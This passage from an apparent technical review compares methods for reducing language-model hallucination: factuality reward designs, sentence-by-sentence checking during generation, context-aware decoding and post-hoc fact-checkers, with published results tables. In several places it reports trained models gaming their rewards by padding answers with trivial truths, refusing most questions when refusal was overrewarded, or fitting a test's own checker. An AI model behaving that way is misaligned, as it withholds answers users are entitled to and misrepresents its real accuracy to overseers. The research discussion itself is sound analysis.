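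The reward for refusing can also be too high. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from the answer part of the reward, while a refusal earns 1. Amatya and colleagues note that this makes refusing the better choice whenever p is below two thirds. In their re-runs, the trained model refused at least 97% of the time when they skipped the preparatory imitation stage or used the learning rate in the released code. With that stage and the lower learning rate given in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%. But the model that Ren and colleagues released refused 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training, and answered two correctly instead of nine.

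*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A judge model compares the answer with a known correct one, not with retrieved evidence. When *TruthRL* uses retrieved passages, it gives them to the model that writes the answer.

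Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, cut its wrong answers with retrieved passages from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without passages, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers slipped from 40.1% to 38.7%. Training seems to have taught the model to use the passages better, whereas without them it mostly learned when to abstain. Scoring abstentions as −1, the same as wrong answers, produced more correct answers with retrieval (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%).

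Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining. The figures below are for CRAG with retrieval. When the model's chance of being right is above the break-even point, answering earns more on average than abstaining.

| Credit for abstaining | Break-even point (%) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
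| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that a credit of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. For a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer, the model trained with a credit of 0.5 scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right credit depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Ren and colleagues also trained the same DeepSeek model with this rule. It answered 61.0% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, compared with 57.7% under their own method, so checking the reasoning reduced wrong answers only slightly on that benchmark.

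### Small units of financial data

In finance, a model often writes with the relevant document in front of it, and the usual mistake is to misreport the document. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, describe an answer about the Chinese distiller Kweichow Moutai. It gave the correct earnings per share, 70.86 yuan, but attached them to 15 May 2025 instead of 31 March. Their method, RLFKV, splits an answer into units with four parts (the company or other entity, the measure, the value and the date), so that a wrong date makes the whole unit wrong. A checker, Qwen3-32B, compares each unit with the retrieved documents. The reward is the average of two scores:

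faithfulness = exp(−η × min(errors, γ))

information = 1 if the answer has at least as many units as the original model's answer, otherwise 0

The number η sets how fast the first score falls with each error, and γ is a cap beyond which further errors cost nothing.

GPT-4o graded each answer 100 if fully correct, 60 if partly correct and 0 if it had significant errors. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 86.5 to 89.5 on a public test of stock descriptions. It rose from 90.2 to 93.3 on a broader set from Ant Group, the Chinese company where Yin and colleagues work. The number of units per answer rose from 13.4 to 13.5 on the public test and from 10.8 to 12.3 on the Ant Group set. Without the information score, faithfulness was nearly as high, but answers to the public test averaged only 12.0 units.

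Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with an all-or-nothing reward. The graded reward led to steadier training and more faithful answers to the Ant Group questions. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, but the two tests differ a good deal. A model given the document can usually correct an error, so it may benefit more from a reward that reflects how many it made. GPT-4o's grading also gave partial credit, which may have favoured the graded reward.

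The information score is flawed because it counts units whether or not they are correct. An answer that has no errors but is one unit short scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Adding an invented unit lowers the faithfulness score but raises the information score to 1, so the total is above 0.5 whatever the value of η.

### Two answers under each rule

The table shows how each rule scores two answers. The long answer makes 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 19 and contradicts one. The short answer makes three claims, all supported. The scores for Meta's reward assume λ = 0 and leave out the judge's bonus. The scores for KnowRL treat the claims as steps in the reasoning and assume that both final answers are correct and properly formatted. The scores for RLFKV assume that η is 0.5 and that the original model's answer had between 4 and 20 units.

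| Rule | Long answer, one contradiction | Short answer, none | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Share of claims supported, as in FLAME | 0.95 | 1 | Short |
| Meta's reward | 0.90 | 0.75 | Long |
| KnowRL | 3.95 | 4 | Short |
| TruthRL, if the mistake makes the answer wrong | −1 | 1 | Short |
| TruthRL, if the mistake is a side detail | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| RLFKV | 0.80 | 0.50 | Long |

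Scoring answers by the share of their claims that are supported also ranks the short answer above the informative one, so scoring claim by claim is not enough. The informative answer ranks first only when the rule rewards the amount of content, as Meta's reward and RLFKV do. Under Meta's reward, it would still rank first even if only the short answer received the judge's bonus of 0.1.

Rewarding supported content can excuse too many errors. Without the bonus, Meta's reward still ranks the long answer first when four of its twenty claims are contradicted (16/21, or 0.76). The answer falls to second only when five are contradicted (15/21, or 0.71). Four mistakes might be tolerable in a casual overview of a city's history, but not in a list of drug doses.

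### The reply to the charge of padding

Critics say claim-level scores encourage models to pad answers with trivial truths, and Chen and colleagues saw this happen with their VeriScore reward. Defenders can reply that this reward, as Chen and colleagues describe it, had no relevance term. Meta's results show the same problem when there is no such term, with a win rate of 43.5%. Adding the judge raised the win rate to 54.4%, while precision fell by only 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer.

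However, the judge's bonus is small. Amatya and colleagues prompted a model trained without it to write a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The output stated that the model had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This scored 0.93 on the precision term, whereas a plain "I don't know" would have scored 0, or 0.1 with the judge's bonus. Even under the full reward, padding therefore scores far higher than a plain "I don't know" when the model has no information about the subject. In their short training runs, including the judge made no measurable difference.

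A more direct remedy is to judge the relevance of every claim. *Thomson* (2026) describes a reward for research reports that weights each claim by its relevance and support, then averages the weights. This depends on a reliable judge of relevance. Amatya and colleagues had two people check a model's relevance labels. On claims where the two people agreed with each other, they accepted 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A penalty based on those labels would often fall on useful claims.

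*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim, so a correct claim scores 1 − ε and an incorrect one scores −ε. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above ε. This discourages guesses, but a trivial truth is almost certain to be correct, so its expected reward is still close to 1 − ε.

Other researchers decide in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question and combines it with a penalty for excessive length and a score for general quality. *From Refuse to Richness* uses a list of key points in a similar way. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents, but uses it to evaluate answers rather than to train models. General remarks about garden design would match nothing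 on a list of facts about Diego Suarez. But a true and useful fact missing from the list would earn no credit for coverage either.

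## The case for checking while the text is being written

With training alone, nothing checks the model's answer to a new question. A check during writing can retrieve evidence about the user's question and supply a fact the model never learned. It can also remove a false statement before the model writes more text that depends on it, though this matters only if early errors cause later ones.

### How far one error leads to another

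A language model generates each word based on everything it has already written, including its own mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether a number is prime. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When shown their own false justifications in isolation, GPT-4 identified 87% as false and ChatGPT 67%.

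The models could identify most of these mistakes, so missing knowledge does not explain them. But both models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues chose questions where an immediate answer is likely to be wrong. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors.

In ordinary long answers the effect looks smaller. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies, put a false detail into the first sentence and let the model continue. Factual precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence. They conclude that longer answers contain more errors mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows well. In their example, though, the false detail is Harrison Ford's date of birth, which little else in a biography depends on.

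Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, which they call weak, and none at greater distances. But only about 9% of the claims were wrong, so this correlation implies that the chance of an error is about 8% after a correct claim and about 18% after a wrong one.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found the same kind of clustering in the Qwen3 models. The larger models made fewer errors, but their errors clustered more. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, compared with 1.71 times in the 8-billion-parameter model.

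Errors may cluster because a model has little information about one part of a topic, so clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore intervened while the model was writing. Wherever its next-word probabilities differed sharply from a stronger model's, a program lowered the probability of the words with the most unusual differences. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. This is good evidence that a correction partway through can reduce later errors, although the corrections relied on a stronger model rather than retrieved evidence.

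Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers in which the model had built on its first mistake, replaced that mistake with the correct fact and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, inserting a different *wrong* fact reduced later errors by about as much. Part of the fall may come from how the answers were selected, since answers picked for building on a mistake would probably contain fewer follow-on errors on any second attempt. When asked directly, the models gave the right answer for only 2 of the 111. One correction didn't supply the facts needed for the next sentence, so a check would have to continue through the whole answer.

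Errors seem to spread more when each step depends heavily on the last. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines chains of language models that pass text from one to the next. Checking at every handover cut the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points, compared with using the same tools only at the end. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examines systems that research a question over many steps. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that appeared to lead to others arose in the first third of the process. The case for early checks is therefore stronger for a long research task than for a biography, where most facts don't depend on one another.

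### Checking each sentence before the next

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, built an early system of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes one sentence, with or without retrieved passages in view.
2. It lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question. For a sentence about Shin Jea-hwan, one question is "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
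3. A search retrieves evidence, and the model labels each detail true, false or lacking enough information.
4. If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model corrects it. If the evidence doesn't mention a detail, the model rewrites the whole sentence.
5. The model checks the new sentence. If a detail still lacks evidence, EVER marks the sentence "not sure", or abstains if the question called for a short answer. Then the model writes the next sentence.

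EVER is stricter than Binary RAR, which lets unmentioned claims pass. Kang and colleagues tested it on the 183 biographies used for FActScore, with models that are now several generations old:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, FActScore (%) | GPT-3.5, FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval and no check | 36.8 | 71.8 |
| Check against the model's own knowledge | 46.7 | 75.2 |
| Check against search results | 76.9 | 94.5 |
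| Retrieval before writing, no check | 79.4 | 92.7 |
| Retrieval before writing, then check | 86.4 | 95.8 |

Retrieval accounts for most of the gain. Showing Llama 2 7B the passages before it wrote raised its FActScore by 42.6 points, and the sentence check added another 7. On GPT-3.5, the check added only 3.1 points beyond retrieval. FActScore doesn't measure coverage, so these figures don't show how many true details were lost because the search missed them.

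A method that repairs finished answers barely helped on Llama 2 7B, scoring 37.8%, but it is designed to preserve the original text. In a closer comparison, which used an older 65-billion-parameter Llama model without retrieval, EVER scored 72.9% and a method that checks a complete draft scored 71.4%.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, EVER gave the exact answer 51.4% of the time. A method that retrieves new passages at each reasoning step but doesn't check the result did so 48.4% of the time. Repeating the correction made little difference. GPT-3.5's biographies scored 94.5% after one round, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four.

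Kang and colleagues also used the corrected biographies as preferred answers in preference tuning. This raised Llama 2 7B's score from 36.8% to 53.9% with no retrieval or checking when the model answered. The same model reached 86.4% when EVER ran while the model was writing, which supports the argument for looking up evidence for each question.

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Their system, EWE, stores retrieved passages in a memory and refreshes it as the answer develops. When EWE finds an error in a sentence, it deletes the sentence, adds the correct fact to the memory and resumes from the same point. In one example, the model writes that the bird-of-paradise plant prefers dry air, and the search finds a source that recommends 60–70% humidity. VeriScore rose by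 2 to 6 points on four sets of questions, with no loss of helpfulness. But EWE's checker was adapted from VeriScore, so the system partly corrected its text to suit the test. The researchers added a human evaluation to see whether the gains were real.

A later test was less favourable. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to check each sentence and had GPT-4o rewrite those it rejected. They used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers. Without retrieved passages, the accuracy score rose from 20.7 to 29.6 for answers by Mistral 7B and from 23.7 to 29.4 for answers by Llama 3.1 8B. But it fell from 34.8 to 29.4 for GPT-4o's own answers.

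All three models ended up with almost the same score, presumably because GPT-4o rewrote much of the text whichever model had written it first. The small checker probably also rejected many of GPT-4o's good sentences. Checking the complete answer gave nearly identical scores, so catching errors early reduced rewriting but didn't improve accuracy here. The check involved no new search, so it didn't test EVER's full method, but it does show that a weak checker can make a strong model's output worse.

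### Adjusting the choice of each word

Retrieved passages may also influence the text too little. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "two", which was correct when its training data was written.

Their remedy, context-aware decoding (CAD), has no separate checker and gives no verdicts. Before each word, the model calculates a score for every possible next word twice, once with the passage and once without it. CAD combines them:

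new score = (1 + α) × score with passage − α × score without passage

A standard function called softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities. In terms of the original probabilities, this is the same as

new probability ∝ p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α

The fraction is above 1 for words the passage makes more likely and below 1 for words it makes less likely. The number α sets how strongly CAD amplifies the difference, and α = 0 gives ordinary writing. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 when the passage conflicted with the model's memory.

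Suppose that only two words are possible and α is 1. The probabilities below are invented:

| Step | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the passage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with the passage | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| p_with² / p_without | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Probability after CAD | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The passage alone didn't change the answer, since "two" still had a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "three". CAD strengthens the passage's influence, making "three" four times as likely as "two".

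Now suppose the model is asked for the capital of France and the passage wrongly names Lyon. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it, the arithmetic is the same as before. CAD gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.8, overriding the model's correct memory, whereas without CAD "Paris" would still have been the more likely answer.

The original tests could not reveal this problem. One of them, NQ-Swap, replaced the right answer in each document with a random name and gave a model a point for repeating that name. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, a large gain in faithfulness to the documents, but the expected answers were false. CAD also raised the score when the documents were correct, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

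Those results have not carried over to newer models. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, retested CAD with α = 1. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the expected answer. The first three columns of results use correct passages and questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last three are for facts that the model knew but the passage misstated. ARR is the paper's new method.

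| Model | Correct passage: ordinary (%) | CAD (%) | ARR (%) | False passage: ordinary (%) | CAD (%) | ARR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5 | 30.4 | 43.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.6 | 14.8 | 36.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 15.8 | 36.9 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 |

With a false passage, ordinary writing was already wrong at least 94% of the time, so CAD could not make it much worse. With correct passages, CAD lowered accuracy by a surprising amount. It amplifies every effect the passage has on the answer, including whether the answer continues or stops. Llama 3 tended to give the right answer and then keep copying the passage, while Qwen2.5 shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Exact matching counts both as wrong, which exaggerates the damage, but a more lenient score based on shared words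 also fell, from 47.7 to 30.7 for Llama 3.

Other researchers have tried to adapt the strength of the adjustment. *CoCoA* (2025) describes one such method, AdaCAD, which sets α separately for each word according to how much the passage changes the probabilities. In the 2026 retest, AdaCAD did much less harm than CAD, but it never reduced the passage's influence. ARR, which can reduce it, compares the model's confidence in its top word with and without the passage. If the passage raises that confidence, ARR amplifies the passage's influence, and otherwise it moves back towards the model's memory.

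In the example above, the passage lowers the top probability from 0.9 to 0.6, so ARR keeps Paris, at about 0.64. The probabilities are the same for Argentina's World Cups, so ARR also keeps "two", which is wrong. No rule based only on these probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

### Ranking possible continuations

A less intrusive method leaves the word probabilities alone and chooses between whole continuations. The model proposes several next sentences, and a checker trained on natural language inference estimates how likely it is that the retrieved passage entails each one. A simple ranking rule is

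score = log p + w × log e

Here p is the probability the model gives the sentence, e is the entailment score and w sets how much the evidence counts. For the chemist whose medal the passage dates to 1964, suppose the model gives the sentence with 1962 a probability of 0.6 and the one with 1964 a probability of 0.3, while their entailment scores are 0.05 and 0.9. With w = 1, ranking by the combined score is the same as ranking by p × e, which is 0.03 for 1962 and 0.27 for 1964, so the system keeps the sentence with 1964.

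Ranking candidate sentences works only if at least one of them is correct. Ranking by entailment also penalises true statements that the passage doesn't mention and favours sentences that merely repeat the passage. To penalise only contradictions, a system could rank by the checker's contradiction score instead.

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model to do much of this itself. The model learns to write markers, called reflection tokens, alongside its ordinary text. When it writes the marker for a search, the system retrieves several passages, and the model writes a candidate continuation from each. The model then uses other markers to grade whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the continuation and whether the continuation is useful. The system uses these grades to choose which candidate enters the answer.

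Self-RAG's gain over plain retrieval was small on biographies. In the figures Kang and colleagues collected, Self-RAG had a FActScore of 81.2% with Llama 2 7B and 80.2% with Llama 2 13B. Plain retrieval scored 79.4% and 79.9%, and EVER with retrieval scored 86.4% and 87.3%. Self-RAG may have scored lower than EVER because it chooses between candidates, while EVER can search again for a specific doubtful detail and correct it.

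### Judging the evidence and the draft

Corrective RAG, from 2024, checks the retrieved passages before the model writes anything. A small evaluator model grades how relevant each passage is to the question. If at least one scores well, the system keeps the useful parts. If all score badly, it discards them and searches the web. If the grades are in between, it uses both the passages and the web results. This protects the model from irrelevant text, but a relevant passage can still be false, and the model can misreport an accurate one.

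PAVE checks for the second of these problems, a draft that goes beyond its evidence. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, describe four steps:

1. The model reduces the retrieved passages to a list of short facts relevant to the question. A rule and its exception become separate facts.
2. It drafts an answer and a brief reason from that list.
3. It scores from 0 to 1 how well the facts support the draft.
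4. If the score is below a fixed threshold, it revises the draft. Otherwise the draft becomes the answer.

PAVE checks a whole draft rather than each sentence, so it is close to post-hoc fact-checking, except that the user never sees the unchecked version. Huang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o mini on 1,000 questions from PubMedQA and 1,000 from SQuAD. PubMedQA contains medical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, while SQuAD questions are answered with a short phrase from a passage.

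| Method | PubMedQA, correct (%) | SQuAD, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 71.2 | 62.4 |
| Fact list with importance weights | 69.8 | 47.7 |
| Support score without a fact list | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| PAVE | 73.3 | 95.1 |

Part of the jump on SQuAD probably comes from shorter answers. In a sample of 100 questions, the typical answer shrank from 71 words with the support score alone to 2 words with PAVE, which is also the typical length of the expected answers. PAVE corrected 23 of the 25 errors and introduced one, but some of the 25 may have been long answers that contained the right phrase.

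Answer length matters less on PubMedQA, where each question has only three possible answers, so the 2.1-point gain there is a better measure of the check's own effect. That is 21 more correct answers in 1,000, and some of the difference may be chance.

### Delay, narrow checks and bad evidence

All these methods slow the answer down. CAD scores each word twice, and PAVE calls the model three times, or four if it revises the draft. With GPT-3.5, EVER averaged between about 2 and 3.25 minutes per biography. A system that checks sentences also has to either hold each one back until it passes or change text the user has already read.

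A sentence-level check can miss errors that arise only when sentences are combined. Suppose two chemists share a name, and a biography takes the birthplace of one and the medal of the other. A search may well find support for every sentence, although neither chemist fits the whole biography. Giving the checker the earlier sentences helps only if it treats them as possibly false. Ko and colleagues trained their checker on examples in which only the last sentence could be false, so once it misses an error, it treats that error as true when checking later sentences.

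Every method that relies on retrieved text is limited by the quality of the search. Kang and colleagues examined 300 details that EVER had labelled as lacking enough information. In 65% of cases the evidence didn't address the detail, and in another 15% it was relevant but the answer had to be inferred. Another 9% were matters of opinion, and 11% were labelling mistakes. Rewriting a sentence because a detail in it received this label can therefore remove something true.

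Irrelevant passages are easier to guard against than false ones. On a set of trivia questions, the supplied passages lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 71.3%. With the same passages, EVER was right on 82.3% of the questions it answered and abstained on 5.3%. EVER checks only whether a source supports a statement, though, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the source may be wrong. If the model writes the correct date and the search finds only a page with the wrong one, EVER will switch to the wrong date before the next sentence begins.

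## The case for checking the finished text

Training a model against contradictions requires access to its weights, and context-aware decoding requires its word probabilities, but post-hoc fact-checking needs only the finished answer. It therefore works on closed commercial models, as *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out. It can also record every claim with its verdict, the passage behind the verdict and any edit. Because the original answer remains intact, a reviewer can compare it with the corrected one and work out how often the checker was right.

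### From a finished answer to an edited one

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system that can edit text from any model. It runs on PaLM, a Google language model, and works in five steps:

1. PaLM reads the answer and writes questions that cover everything in it. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
2. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages, and a ranking model picks the most relevant four-sentence passage.
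3. PaLM works out how the answer and the passage would each respond to the question, then decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the answer to match the passage and changes as little else as possible.
5. The system selects up to five passages to show the reader as evidence.

One answer stated that an Indian pay commission had submitted its report in 2016. The retrieved passage gave the date as 19 November 2015, so RARR changed only the year.

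RARR uses questions as search queries because searching with the claim itself tends to find pages that repeat it. For example, searching with a sentence that named California as the top peach-producing state found an article that repeated the claim, while searching with "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

An editor could make any answer perfectly supported by replacing it with the text of a retrieved page. Gao and colleagues therefore measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that human judges found fully supported by the passages. Preservation is 0 if the edit changes the intent of the text, and otherwise

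preservation = 1 − (character edits / length of the original)

with a minimum of 0. On PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4%, with a preservation score of 83.1%. An older editor, EFEC, raised attribution to 48.3%, but its preservation score was only 10.4%, partly because it often reduced the whole answer to one sentence. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 answers by hand until every sentence had support, they still preserved 88% of the text. RARR's modest gain therefore isn't the most that light editing can achieve.

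RARR edits a claim only when the evidence contradicts it, so it usually keeps claims for which it finds no evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these claims are hallucinations.

SAFE (2024) follows a similar procedure but only evaluates the text. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a language model splits a long answer into individual facts, sends a Google query for each one and reasons about the results. The output is a count of supported and unsupported facts. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search and got similar counts, with a correlation of 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

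A newer checker, *EAVer* (2026), runs fewer searches by grouping claims about the same person or thing. It searches for a group only if its confidence in at least one of the claims is medium or low. The drawback is that it doesn't search for a group of false claims if its confidence in every claim is high.

### Rewriting only the false claims

RAC, the 2024 method from Li and Flanigan, retrieves documents once, using the user's question. It splits the answer into atomic claims and labels each one true, false or not mentioned. It then corrects the false claims and revises the answer to match. It keeps claims that the documents don't mention, because removing them gave worse results in early tests.

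Li and Flanigan also tried correcting every claim without first judging it. The table gives FActScores for biographies, with each model checking and correcting its own text.

| Model | Written without retrieval: unedited (%) | Every claim corrected (%) | Only false claims corrected (%) | Written with retrieval: unedited (%) | Every claim corrected (%) | Only false claims corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
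| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.8 |

When a model had access to the retrieved documents while writing, about nine in ten of its claims were already right. Correcting every claim therefore risked introducing errors into many that were right, and Llama 2's score fell by almost nine points. Judging each claim before correcting it prevented this drop, but the improvement over retrieval alone was at most half a point.

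Without retrieval, about half of the smaller models' claims were wrong, so correcting every claim worked much better than checking first. The small models seldom recognised their errors, so checking first left most of them in place. When GPT-3.5 did the checking and correcting, Llama 2's biographies reached 70.1% instead of 50.4%. This fits a warning in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* that a model checking its own text may repeat the bias that caused the error.

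Li and Flanigan also ran RARR on the biographies that GPT-3.5 had written with retrieval, and the FActScore fell from 93.4% to 85.5%. RARR edits the text again after each question, so one bad edit can affect the next. RAC corrects the claims separately and revises the answer once.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways to handle an unsupported claim once a system has found it. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents, in which human annotators had marked every passage that the documents did not support. A hallucination here is therefore text with no basis in the source, whether or not it is true.

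A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers, and a program split these into 7,926 claims. The checker, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. It scored 3,014 claims below 0.5, and each of them then received three treatments:

- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Replacement** substitutes the most similar piece of the source. If the substitute fails a further check, the system deletes the claim.
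- **Rewriting** asks a smaller model for a corrected version. If that fails the further check, the system tries replacement, then deletion.

The further check rejects any new text containing a number, date or name that is not in the source. It also has the checker score the text again.

One answer said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both claims, while replacement and rewriting each kept only the one about the prison term.

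Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination:

| Treatment | Claims deleted | Text kept (%) | Judged hallucinatory by Qwen (%) | By Llama (%) | By Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 99.2 |
| Deletion | 3,014 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 65.3 | 95.0 |
| Replacement | 2,248 | about 75 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 96.4 |
| Rewriting | 1,642 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 97.7 |

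Deletion reduced judged hallucination the most but kept the least text, while rewriting reduced it the least and kept the most. Even when rewriting, the system deleted more than half of the claims it tried to repair, because no new version of them passed the check.

The judges rank the treatments in the same order, but their percentages are not reliable. Before any editing, Qwen flagged hallucinations in 74.4% of the 176 answers that the human annotators had marked as clean, and Gemma in 97.7%. A judge that flags clean answers this often will probably flag more in longer answers, so deletion may lead partly because it produces shorter ones.

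Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the human-annotated text, and 1,206 of these (17.4%) were unsupported. The checker flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 were unsupported. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that were unsupported, was 0.401. Its recall, the share of unsupported claims that it flagged, was 0.858.

Deleting everything the checker flagged would leave 4,337 of these claims, of which only 171 (3.9%) are unsupported. So a checker that was wrong about three in five of the claims it flagged could still remove most of the unsupported content, but it would also remove 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims (27%). That loss might be acceptable in a short medical summary, where an invented detail could do harm, but much less so when readers need a detailed answer.

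The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean. These answers kept 74.6% of their text on average after deletion and 90.0% after rewriting. The system edits so much partly because it treats claims the source doesn't mention the same way as claims the source contradicts, whereas RAC would leave the unmentioned claims alone.

A system can keep more of the text without preserving its meaning. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the classy ambience with a source sentence complaining about the menu. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both how many claims gain support and how much of the originally supported content remains. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured the amount of text kept, but not whether readers would find the edited answers complete or useful.

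### Auditing every objection

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined the checker itself, using the record that a post-hoc check leaves. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 answered from parametric knowledge. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims the checker refuted, and the check began again, for up to three rounds of correction.

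Masimov and colleagues tested four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines, running each three times, which gave 1,920 final answers. On the first pass, the checker marked 606 claims as refuted. The researchers audited all 606 by hand, and a physician confirmed the ones they classed as real hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9 |
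| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 38.8 |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8.3 |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1 |

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on how the system searched the guidelines. Researchers who trusted the checker would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were.

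Version mismatches arise because the society revises its guidelines every few years, and a model may give a threshold from an earlier edition. Masimov and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the threshold comes from a real guideline. But a doctor who needs the current guideline would still want it changed. Counting the checker's 37 objections of this kind as useful raises its overall precision from 47% to 53%.

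The 606 objections concerned only 160 distinct claims, because the same errors came up in several runs and searches. Of these claims, 59 were real hallucinations. Two thirds of the 59 gave a wrong number or misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain.

A single run caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the 59 may not have appeared in every run. If so, the single-run figures are too low, and the gain from checking one answer three times might be smaller than the difference between these figures.

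### How a poor checker can still improve a text

When the checker wrongly refutes a correct claim, it does harm only if the rewriting step then makes the claim incorrect. In the cardiology audit, this happened to 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted (20%). The others mostly stayed correct or became weaker. The rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 real hallucinations (64%).

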